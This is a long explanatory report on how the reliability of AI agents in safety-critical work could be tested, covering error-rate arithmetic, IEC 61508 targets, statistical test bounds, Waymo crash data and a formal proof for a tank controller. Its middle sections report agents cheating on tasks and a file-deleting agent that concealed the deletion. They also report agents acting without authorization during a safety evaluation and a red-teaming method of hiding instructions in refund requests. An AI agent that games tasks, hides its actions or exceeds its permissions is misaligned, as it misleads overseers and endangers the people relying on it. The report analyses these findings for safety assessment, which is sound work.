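Recalls of AI devices in general are also a reason for concern. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 such devices to 182 recalls, according to Reuters. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules.

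### An illustration: refunds and reactor adjustments

The same error rate can be acceptable in one job and alarming in another. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent makes one error in every 1,000 actions. One copy issues 10,000 refunds a day for a shop. Another adjusts a chemical reactor once a minute, and one in 1,000 of its errors is dangerous, meaning it could lead to harm if nothing stops it.

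Refunds: 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 errors a day

Reactor: 1,440 ÷ 1,000 = 1.44 errors a day, of which 1.44 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00144 are dangerous

The reactor agent therefore makes a dangerous error about once every 694 days, or 1.9 years. In that time, the refund agent gets nearly 7,000 refunds wrong. If these mistakes average $50 each, they add up to about $350,000, and the shop can correct many of them. The Texas City explosion killed 15 people and cost more than $1.5 billion.

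The shop would also learn its error rate sooner, because ten errors a day would show up in customers' complaints and an ordinary audit. The reactor's owner has about a 59% chance of seeing no dangerous errors in the first year, and might then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't make them.

The result depends heavily on the share of errors that are dangerous, which is the hardest number to know in advance. The reactor agent would make a dangerous error every week on average if the share were one in ten, but only about every 1,900 years if it were one in a million. The share depends on the reactor as well as the agent, because a temperature error that is harmless in one process can start a runaway reaction in another.

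The calculation also treats errors as independent, but an agent that relies on a faulty gauge may repeat the same mistake every minute until someone notices. If errors were independent, 100 reactors would together have about one dangerous error a week, but a shared fault could affect many of the reactors within the same hour.

### Do existing protective layers make this unnecessary?

A plant engineer could object that a dangerous error leads to an accident only if the plant's protections also fail. Plants have alarms, interlocks, relief valves and safety instrumented systems because controllers and people make mistakes. The Therac-20 supports this objection, since its protective circuits made a potentially lethal software fault harmless. If a reactor's protective layers are reliable enough, its owner may be able to tolerate an agent that makes a dangerous error every 1.9 years.

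But the layers have to work independently of the agent and of each other, and at Texas City they did not. Designers can also remove layers because they trust the software, as AECL did. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup might share a fault with the system it is meant to check.

People are a protective layer too, and companies may employ fewer of them once an agent is running the plant. In March 2025, CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* listed only one of the inquiry's 26 recommendations as still open. That recommendation would have the US workplace safety regulator require companies to review the safety effects of organizational changes, including staff and budget cuts. Under the existing federal rule on process safety, a refinery could install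 an agent and cut its operators without having to review how the cuts affect safety.

The objection is even weaker outside chemical plants. On the 737 MAX, the main protection against a false activation was the pilots' reaction. In surgery, the surgeon may be the only protection against a misplaced instrument injuring an artery, and may be relying on the same wrong image.

### Consequences matter more than hardware

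The amount of evidence an agent needs should depend on the harm its errors can cause, whether or not it controls an actuator. A robot vacuum cleaner has motors and wheels but can do little worse than damage furniture. An agent that edits drug doses in hospital records controls no machinery, but a nurse may give a patient a wrong dose it entered. TruDi does not control the surgeon's instruments either, but a wrong position on its screen can lead to a serious injury.

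Hardware is still a useful warning sign, because digital work is usually easier to make reversible. A shop can hold large refunds for a day before paying them, and a hospital can require a pharmacist to check every changed dose. But owners of physical equipment can often reduce the stakes in other ways, such as storing less flammable material or keeping people farther away. If BP had moved the trailers, the explosion might have killed no one, even if the tower's controls had been no more reliable.

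## How low-harm digital agents are tested, and what that leaves unknown

The shop whose agent issues 10,000 refunds a day can try the agent out, fix what goes wrong and watch for complaints. It doesn't need a mathematical proof. Companies test most digital agents in roughly this way today. Practice varies, but a careful company usually goes through six steps.

### From benchmark to rollback

The company first runs the agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and calculates an average success rate, often from a single run. The company's own staff then use the agent for a while, perhaps on last month's refund requests, and report anything odd.

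The third method is adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which people try to make the agent misbehave, for instance by hiding an instruction in the text of a refund request. Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes its safety tests of AI models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes contests where outsiders attack anonymous models for prize money. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant.

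The company then releases the agent to a small share of customers and monitors the results. With 1% of the shop's customers, the agent handles 100 refunds a day. If a faulty version gets one refund in twenty wrong, at $50 a mistake, the shop loses about $250 on the first day. A full release would have cost $25,000. The last step, once complaints arrive, is to restore the earlier version and correct the refunds.

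Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends a stricter form of this routine. A company would set minimum scores for an agent to reach before it leaves its isolated test environment, repeat the tests at intervals, and report and analyse incidents as aviation does. The tests need repeating because suppliers often update their models, and an update can make an agent less consistent even if its average score rises.

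### When this is enough

The routine works for the shop because the agent makes mistakes often enough for the shop to notice them and learn about the agent from them. Each mistake costs little and can usually be corrected, and a wrong refund to one customer does not harm the next. More checking before release could easily cost more than the mistakes it prevented.

Digital agents don't always meet these conditions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents users reported in public posts. About 79% caused either no real damage or a loss the user could recover, but 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. These shares are only a rough guide, because a language model graded the incidents, nobody verified the reports, and people probably post more often about dramatic failures than dull ones. Containment can also fail. Stokel-Walker's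 *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes agents that took unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation.

Many of a reactor agent's errors would meet all four conditions, since they would only waste some steam or spoil a batch. The dangerous errors would not meet all four, because they would be too rare for a few months of monitoring to reveal, nobody can reverse an explosion, and the damage may spread beyond the plant.

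In medicine, one action usually harms only one patient, but a surgeon can't undo a cut through the wrong duct. Errors can also be hard to see because patients are already ill. When one gets worse, the staff may blame the disease or the ordinary risks of treatment. A hospital in Yakima ruled out an overdose even though its patient had radiation burns.

An aircraft accident, by contrast, is hard to miss, and investigators usually find the cause. But hundreds of people can die in the accident that first reveals a fault. Monitoring revealed the fault in MCAS only after one fatal crash, and regulators grounded the fleet only after a second. Going back to the earlier version is also harder in the air. A shop can switch its agent off and let requests wait overnight, but an aircraft needs something else to fly it as soon as the agent stops.

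Releasing the agent to a small share of users exposes fewer people to its failures, but it protects less well against rare failures than common ones because a small trial can take a long time to reveal them. If 100 reactors would together produce a dangerous error about once a week, a trial on one of them would take a hundred times longer, or 1.9 years on average, to produce the first.

### What an average success rate hides

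Even for digital work, an agent's average score omits much of what a user needs to know. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what it omits. They found four recurring concerns in how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge equipment, and turned them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
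|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Order of actions | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether the runs take similar time, money and computing |
| Robustness | Faults | How well success holds up when tools fail |
| | Environment | How well it holds up when data formats and tool names change |
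| | Prompt | How well it holds up when the instructions have new wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence |
| | Discrimination | Whether it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
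| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they happen |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to simulated customers and changing bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

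Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tested the agents with reworded instructions, with altered data formats, and with a one-in-five chance of a fault in each tool call. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model checked the record for broken rules.

Outcome consistency starts from p, the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A result that is either a pass or a fail has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of (2p − 1)² for the task. The metric is the average over all T tasks:

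outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

If an agent solves a task in four runs out of five, then p = 0.8 and its consistency score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. With three successes out of five, the score is 0.04. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because both are perfectly consistent.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. The first always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the other two. The second solves every task in four runs out of five. Both have an average success rate of 80%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. A plant's owner could give an operator the two tasks the first agent fails, but an operator would have to check all of the second agent's work.

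A consistent system can still be unsafe. MCAS responded to the false reading the same way every time. Consistency helps only if someone has found the tasks the system fails.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, which averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe.

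Outcome consistency was among the weakest results. *New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study with 14 models, gave a range of 30% to 75%. They have since corrected a mistake in how that version stated the calculation, so the range may not match the final results. The variation is surprising because, wherever the supplier allowed it, the researchers had turned off the setting that makes a language model vary its answers. Small rounding differences and the load on the supplier's servers can still change the output. By contrast, the reactor's valve formula always gives the same opening at the same temperature.

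The runs also tended to use similar actions in a different order. Order rarely matters when an agent is looking things up, but it can matter a great deal in a plant, where opening an outlet valve before starting the feed pump is very different from opening it three hours later. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

Newer models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, and they broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models also handled faults and changed data formats well. But nine in ten of the simulated faults were obvious failures, such as timeouts and error messages, and none was a believable false reading. The study therefore doesn't show how an agent would handle a fault like the one at Texas City, where the level gauge kept showing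 plausible but wrong numbers.

Rewording the instructions still lowered some models' success, especially on GAIA. On τ-bench, the models' confidence was generally no better than chance at separating their successes from their failures, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were partial exceptions. In a control room, an agent with this weakness would not reliably call the operator when it was likely to fail.

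Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tested only one software setup per benchmark. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and the language model that judged safety can make mistakes. Turning off the variation may also have made agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since.

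The agents in these two benchmarks worked with web pages, files and a simulated airline's records, not physical equipment, so their scores can't be applied to an agent controlling a valve or a surgical arm. The testing method still applies. An engineer could repeat a simulated plant upset five times, change the wording of an alarm, and see whether the agent still did the same thing.

### Why a cheating rate is not an accident rate

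Gray Swan's narrower tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent whose job was to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures are imprecise. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate on this test could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. Faisal notes that Gray Swan funds the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

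The 0.8% figure is a rate per run, while regulators state aviation safety targets per flight hour, so comparing them requires knowing how often the agent runs. At 0.8%, an agent cheats once in 125 runs on average. That is about once every 21 hours if it starts a run every ten minutes, or about once every four months if it runs once a day.

An agent's accident rate could also differ from its cheating rate. Accidents could be much rarer than cheating if most cheats in a plant only falsify a report. But an agent that almost never cheats could have accidents more often than it cheats, because it could follow every rule and still cause an explosion by trusting a faulty gauge.

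Gray Swan's researchers wrote the 25 scenarios and gave each the same weight in the average, but one kind of situation might arise at a plant thousands of times a year and another once in a decade. An engineer would need to know how often each occurs to turn a test result into an accident rate. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about reliability in general. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, and nobody has a fixed list of the conditions a general-purpose agent will meet.

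The rate of cheating can change a great deal with the setting, even for the same model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but increased it in four models. Other agents also affect the rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with more than 20,000 agents, some of them connected in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Multiplying a single-agent rate by the number of agents would badly underestimate the total, because the failures are not independent.

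Testers can also miss cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the language model that reviews the runs may overlook some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids part of this problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks and using a program that can reliably detect when an agent takes them. This method may still miss shortcuts the tester never thought of.

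A high rate of cheating is still a useful warning. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view in its title, and Vaid offers some support for it. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. A plant's owner could reasonably reject a model for cheating in half its runs, but would need other evidence to accept one that cheated in 0.8%.

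### Will better models be reliable anyway?

A software developer might argue that this won't matter for long, because models will become reliable as they improve, without any separate effort. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true in the limit, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. Gray Swan also found that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, but Opus 5.5 in only 4.1%.

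Those gains may come from the separate effort that the developer thinks unnecessary. AI companies know that their models cheat and have good commercial reasons to train them not to. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies also trained for calibration and rule-following, because both improved noticeably in their results while consistency improved little. Since the companies don't publish their training methods, outsiders can't confirm this. But to support the developer's argument, reliability would have to improve without anyone aiming for it, and these results don't clearly show that it did.

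It is also doubtful that reliability will improve in a straight line. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that agents acting alone in high-stakes work need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. Getting from 90% to 99.999% takes four such cuts. If each took two years, all four would take eight. They did not measure this difficulty, however, and forecasters have often underestimated AI.

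Greater ability can also make the remaining failures worse, even if their rate stays the same. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm.

Even if the developer turns out to be right, a plant's owner would need a way to know when agents had become reliable enough. The two benchmarks together give 955 ordinary runs per model. An agent that failed once in 100,000 tasks would have about a 99% chance of passing all 955. An agent that failed ten times as often would have about a 91% chance, so a perfect score would barely help the owner tell the two apart.

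## How much testing would show that dangerous failures are rare enough

How long a clean test has to last depends on how rare the failures must be. Some industries have set a number for this.

### The targets

The international standard IEC 61508 sets targets for safety functions, such as a circuit that cuts off a reactor's steam when the pressure gets too high. The targets have four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs). If a plant needs the function at most once a year, the standard limits how often it may fail when needed. If the plant needs it more often, or all the time, the standard limits its dangerous failures per hour.

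| Grade | Chance of failing when called | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns express roughly the same risk. If a plant calls a function once a year and the function fails one time in ten, it fails about once in ten years. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so this rate is about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour.

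These grades are for safety functions. An agent with a sound safety function behind it can have a looser target.

Aviation's best-known target is stricter than most of those in the table. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's figure of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Regulators originally reached it by rough reasoning. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those. That gave a total limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for system failures, which the regulators divided among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures. The limits are looser for less severe failures. For a "Major" failure, which is how Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS, the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 10,000 times higher.

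Medical device rules mostly set no single limit on risk, partly because they cover everything from thermometers to heart pumps. A risk of death that nobody would accept from a thermometer may be worth taking for a patient who will die without the pump. The risk-management standard ISO 14971 therefore leaves each manufacturer to set its own limits and weigh the remaining risk against the benefit. Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, manufacturers assessing risks must assume that the software will fail, because experts have no agreed way to estimate how often it will.

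### What a clean test can show

A short calculation links the length of a clean test to the failure rate it can rule out. Suppose a controller runs K times an hour, and each run has the same small chance p of a dangerous failure. Failures then arrive at a constant average rate of λ = Kp per hour, and

chance of no failure in t hours = (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ e^(−λt)

A higher rate makes a clean test less likely. The chance falls to 5% when

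e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/t

If the true rate were above 3/t, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure. After a test without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/t. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests, not the probability that this particular controller is good enough.

The FKDPP controller's 35-day trial at Yokkaichi gives one value for t, and the targets give others:

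840 clean hours: rate below 3 ÷ 840 = 0.0036 per hour, or one failure every 280 hours

Target of 10⁻⁵ per hour: 3 ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 300,000 clean hours, or about 34 years

Target of 10⁻⁹ per hour: 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion clean hours, or about 342,000 years

The trial could not rule out a rate of one dangerous failure every twelve days. Four years of continuous running, if every hour counted, would rule out failures more frequent than one every 16 months. That is a respectable record for two valves, but a controller would need more than eight times as long to meet the 10⁻⁵ target by testing alone.

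For equipment that acts only when called, engineers count demands instead of hours. To show that a shutdown function fails less than 1 time in 100, they need about 300 demands without a failure, because a function that failed 1 time in 100 would have just under a 5% chance of passing them all. This is practical because engineers can usually create the demands themselves. SIL 4 would take at least 30,000 demands. The same arithmetic applies to surgery. The surgical robot SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders in its test, but a robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have a 5% chance of doing the same.

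Good systems can also fail a test of the minimum length. A controller whose true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour has only a 5% chance of running for 300,000 hours without a failure, and one with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. If a single failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the test has to be more than 50% longer.

### When the clock goes back to zero

The bound requires that no failure occurred, so testers need a way to detect failures. If an interlock blocks an agent's dangerous command, nobody gets hurt, but the agent has still failed, and a log that records only accidents would miss that failure.

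The test conditions must also match those of later use. The controller at Yokkaichi has to cope with changes in the outside temperature, but its 840-hour trial ran from mid-January to late February and so didn't test it in summer heat. Plants also go through rarer conditions, such as start-ups after maintenance, and an average over ordinary hours can hide a high failure rate in these.

Finally, the software has to stay the same. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations it used to handle well, so strictly, t goes back to zero. Suppose a supplier updates the language model behind an agent every three months. Each version then runs for about 2,190 hours at a given plant, which is only enough to rule out failures more frequent than about one a month. Ten years without a dangerous failure would therefore count as forty separate three-month tests, each of a different agent.

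A supplier could reasonably object that most updates change little, so some of the old evidence should still count. With hand-written software, engineers can sometimes support this by showing which parts of the program an edit can't affect. That is much harder with a retrained network. They could compare the old and new versions on millions of recorded situations, but they would learn little about situations missing from the recordings.

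### The argument from 1993

The same is true of ordinary software, as two papers argued in 1993. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Butler and Finelli, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and with ten thousand copies running together, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

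The two NASA researchers then asked whether engineers could shorten the wait by finding bugs, fixing them, and extrapolating from the improvement. Earlier experiments had tracked six programs this way. One program still failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed, but on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 bugs were fixed. But each successive bug causes failures less often, and at ten inputs a second, the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to find. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

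They also examined a remedy that people now propose for AI agents, which is to have several versions vote. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two of them fail together. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² per run

At one run a second, this comes to about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, even though testers could measure each program's own failure rate in a few weeks. But if the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour, a million times worse. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult, and three language models that learned from much of the same text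 are likely to share some mistakes too. Ruling out such shared failures would take a test as long as the one the voting was supposed to avoid.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the other paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by considering what a record without failures should make people believe about the future. If engineers start with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t. For example, 840 hours without failure would give even odds of 840 more. In a separate paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

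Butler and Finelli thought this left two unappealing choices, to accept much lower targets or to stop asking for experimental proof of the high ones. This is also awkward for supporters of formal verification, because no test could confirm that software developed with proofs reaches 10⁻⁹.

They also predicted that major disasters would become more frequent unless engineers greatly changed how they designed and verified such software. This hasn't happened in aviation, where fatal airline accidents have become much rarer per flight since 1993, while software has taken over more of the flying. A system can be extremely safe without anyone being able to show it by testing, because a dangerous system can have the same clean test record.

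Butler and Finelli's argument also does not rule out measuring reliability against lower targets. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He thinks they should do so where they can, because British safety practice requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and without a number they may miss chances to reduce them. A plant whose other protections let it tolerate one dangerous agent failure in ten years is much closer to the cases Ashmore thinks can be quantified than to those Butler and Finelli discuss.

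### Simulated hours

A test that would take 34 years in real time could be run in simulation instead, and for some agents the number of runs needed is feasible. Alhazmi's language-model supervisor, which made at most 12 decisions in a two-day run of a simulated plant, would need 6,250 clean runs to cover 300,000 hours. That is 160 times the 39 runs done with each model configuration, but the obstacle is money. Even showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 62.5 million runs, which would be expensive but more practical than testing for 342,000 years.

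Butler and Finelli had noticed that systems with less frequent inputs need less testing time. They calculated how long a tester would wait to see one failure at their target failure rate for flight, if each test input took a tenth of a second. The wait is 1.14 million years for a system that takes ten inputs a second, about 32 years for one that takes an input an hour, and 16 days for one that takes an input a month. But they cautioned that slow systems usually do more work on each input, so each test takes longer, and that somebody or something has to judge whether each answer was right. In a simulated plant, a program can at least check whether the pressure went over its limit.

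The bigger problem is that simulated hours give the failure rate in the simulator. The real rate has another part:

real rate = rate from situations the simulator includes + rate from situations it leaves out

More simulated hours reduce only the uncertainty about the first part. Suppose that about once in ten years a plant meets a situation the simulator's designers did not think of, and the agent always fails in it. Those failures alone would amount to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which exceeds the 10⁻⁵ target, and a billion simulated hours without a failure would not reveal them. A simulator of the Texas City tower would have had to include the faulty gauge, alarm and sight glass at the same time.

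### Making rare events common

Ordinary simulation wastes most of its time on quiet hours. Engineers can instead produce the dangerous conditions deliberately and correct for this afterwards, a method statisticians call importance sampling. If a condition x occurs with probability p(x) in real life and q(x) in the test, each failure under that condition counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the failures in n runs

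Suppose a level sensor freezes in one start-up in 10,000. Engineers simulate 10,000 start-ups and freeze the sensor in half of them. The agent mishandles 10 of those 5,000 and handles every other start-up correctly. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 10 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000, or one failure in 5 million start-ups. With ordinary sampling, engineers would have needed an average of 5 million simulated start-ups to see the first failure.

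This method may be the best use of a testing budget for equipment with well-known ways of failing. But the estimate depends on the one-in-10,000 figure being right. If sensors freeze ten times as often, the agent is ten times as dangerous as estimated. Testers also have to know which conditions to make more common. Engineers know to include frozen sensors and stuck valves, but a neural network may fail on an unremarkable combination of readings that no engineer would have thought to list.

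### Evidence from before the test

The 3/t bound leaves out whatever engineers knew before the test began. Bayesian methods let them include that knowledge by assigning a starting probability to each possible failure rate, then updating those probabilities as hours pass without a failure.

Suppose they think a new controller has a 90% chance of being good, with one dangerous failure in a million hours, and a 10% chance of being bad, with one in a thousand. A bad controller has a 43% chance of getting through 840 hours without a failure, and a good one almost always does. After a clean trial of that length,

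chance that it is bad = (0.10 × 0.43) ÷ (0.10 × 0.43 + 0.90 × 1.00) ≈ 4.6%

After 5,000 hours without a failure, the chance that the controller is bad is below 0.1%. A few months of testing can therefore largely rule out a bad controller, provided the engineers were right that these were the only two possibilities.

But the controller might instead fail once in 100,000 hours. It would then have a 95% chance of running for 5,000 hours without failing, compared with 99.5% for one that fails once in a million hours, so the test hardly helps to tell them apart. Which rate engineers believe afterwards depends almost entirely on what they believed at the start. If they have only a few thousand hours for testing and want to claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, nearly all of their confidence has to come from something other than the test.

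For conventional equipment, evidence of safety can also come from the record of similar products over decades or from a design simple enough to analyse completely. Learned controllers have few predecessors and are hard to analyse. Aviation engineers face the same difficulty. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, found continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence and called for better ways to handle uncertainty in the models.

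### Large fleets

A company with many copies of an agent can collect hours of real operation quickly. A hundred reactors running the same version would reach 300,000 hours in 125 days. But the reactors would have to be similar enough for one's failure-free hours to count for another, and plants tend to differ in their equipment and materials. Pooling works better for self-driving cars on city streets, and they have produced the best evidence of this kind for any AI system that acts in the physical world.

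By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is roughly 183 crashes instead of 1,024, or 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. The analysis counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Differences this large are very unlikely to be luck.

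The figures are Waymo's own, but it publishes the data behind them, and IIHS, an institute funded by US car insurers, has independently checked an earlier period. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police and found 68% fewer than for human drivers. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's figure. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies, because US rules make them report crashes but not miles.

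Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. Human drivers in the US cover nearly 100 million miles per fatal accident, according to government data cited by the car website InsideEVs, so they would have had about three in the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the bound would show only that such crashes happen less than once per 90 million miles, which is about the human average. That average includes freeways and country roads, so it is not an exact match for city streets.

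Waymo does have some evidence from deliberately chosen rare events. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put the Waymo software in the place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging about the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause, but they provide little evidence about fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, since the sample included none.

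Waymo's success also depends on the standard it has to beat. Human drivers injure people often enough that a fleet can show it does better within a few years. Surgery might be similar. If surgeons damaged the wrong duct in one in 300 gallbladder removals, about 900 operations without such an injury would show that a robot did better. The standard for airliners is much stricter. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles are about 13.6 million hours, and that many hours without a failure would support a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Supporting aviation's 10⁻⁹ would take 60 billion miles without a failure.

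Waymo's miles also come from many versions of its software. The company pools them because each version alone would have too little data, and it points out that recent versions account for most of the distance. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has made the roads safer, but it doesn't show that a new release will be safe. Waymo instead checks each release beforehand using separate tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence.

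The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles. On November 11, 2026, California barred the company's cars from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The state's motor vehicle department said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. After the ban, the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

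## What a mathematical proof can establish about an agent

Unlike a test, a formal proof covers every case in its model of the equipment. A storage tank is a simple enough example for a complete proof.

### A proof about a tank

An agent controls the inlet valve of a tank that overflows if the level goes above 10 m. The level never rises faster than 0.02 m per second, the valve shuts fully within 30 seconds of a command to close, and the level sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 m. The designers add a simple circuit that overrides the agent and closes the valve whenever the sensor reads 9.3 m or more. The reading is below 9.3 m when the agent takes over.

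The claim is that the tank never overflows, whatever the agent commands. To prove it, pick any moment.

- If the sensor reads less than 9.3 m at that moment, the true level is below 9.3 + 0.1 = 9.4 m, and the tank has not overflowed.
- If the sensor reads 9.3 m or more, go back to when the reading was last below 9.3 m. The true level was then at most 9.4 m. The circuit has been closing the valve ever since, so liquid has flowed in for at most another 30 seconds.

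highest possible level = 9.3 + 0.1 + (0.02 × 30) = 10.0 m

Every moment falls under one of these two cases, so the level never goes above 10 m.

The calculation holds for any agent that can't interfere with the sensor, the circuit or the valve. The agent could be a formula, a neural network or a language model, and it could even be trying to flood the plant. The calculation would not cover an agent that can replace sensor readings, as Honeywell's can.

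The calculation leaves no margin. With a limit of 9.4 m, the proof fails because the level could reach 10.1 m if the sensor reads 0.1 m too low, the inflow is at its maximum and the valve takes the full 30 seconds. The proof also assumes that the circuit reads the sensor continuously. If it reads the sensor only once a second, the level can rise another 0.02 m before the circuit reacts, so the designers would have to lower the limit to 9.28 m.

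### System, environment and property

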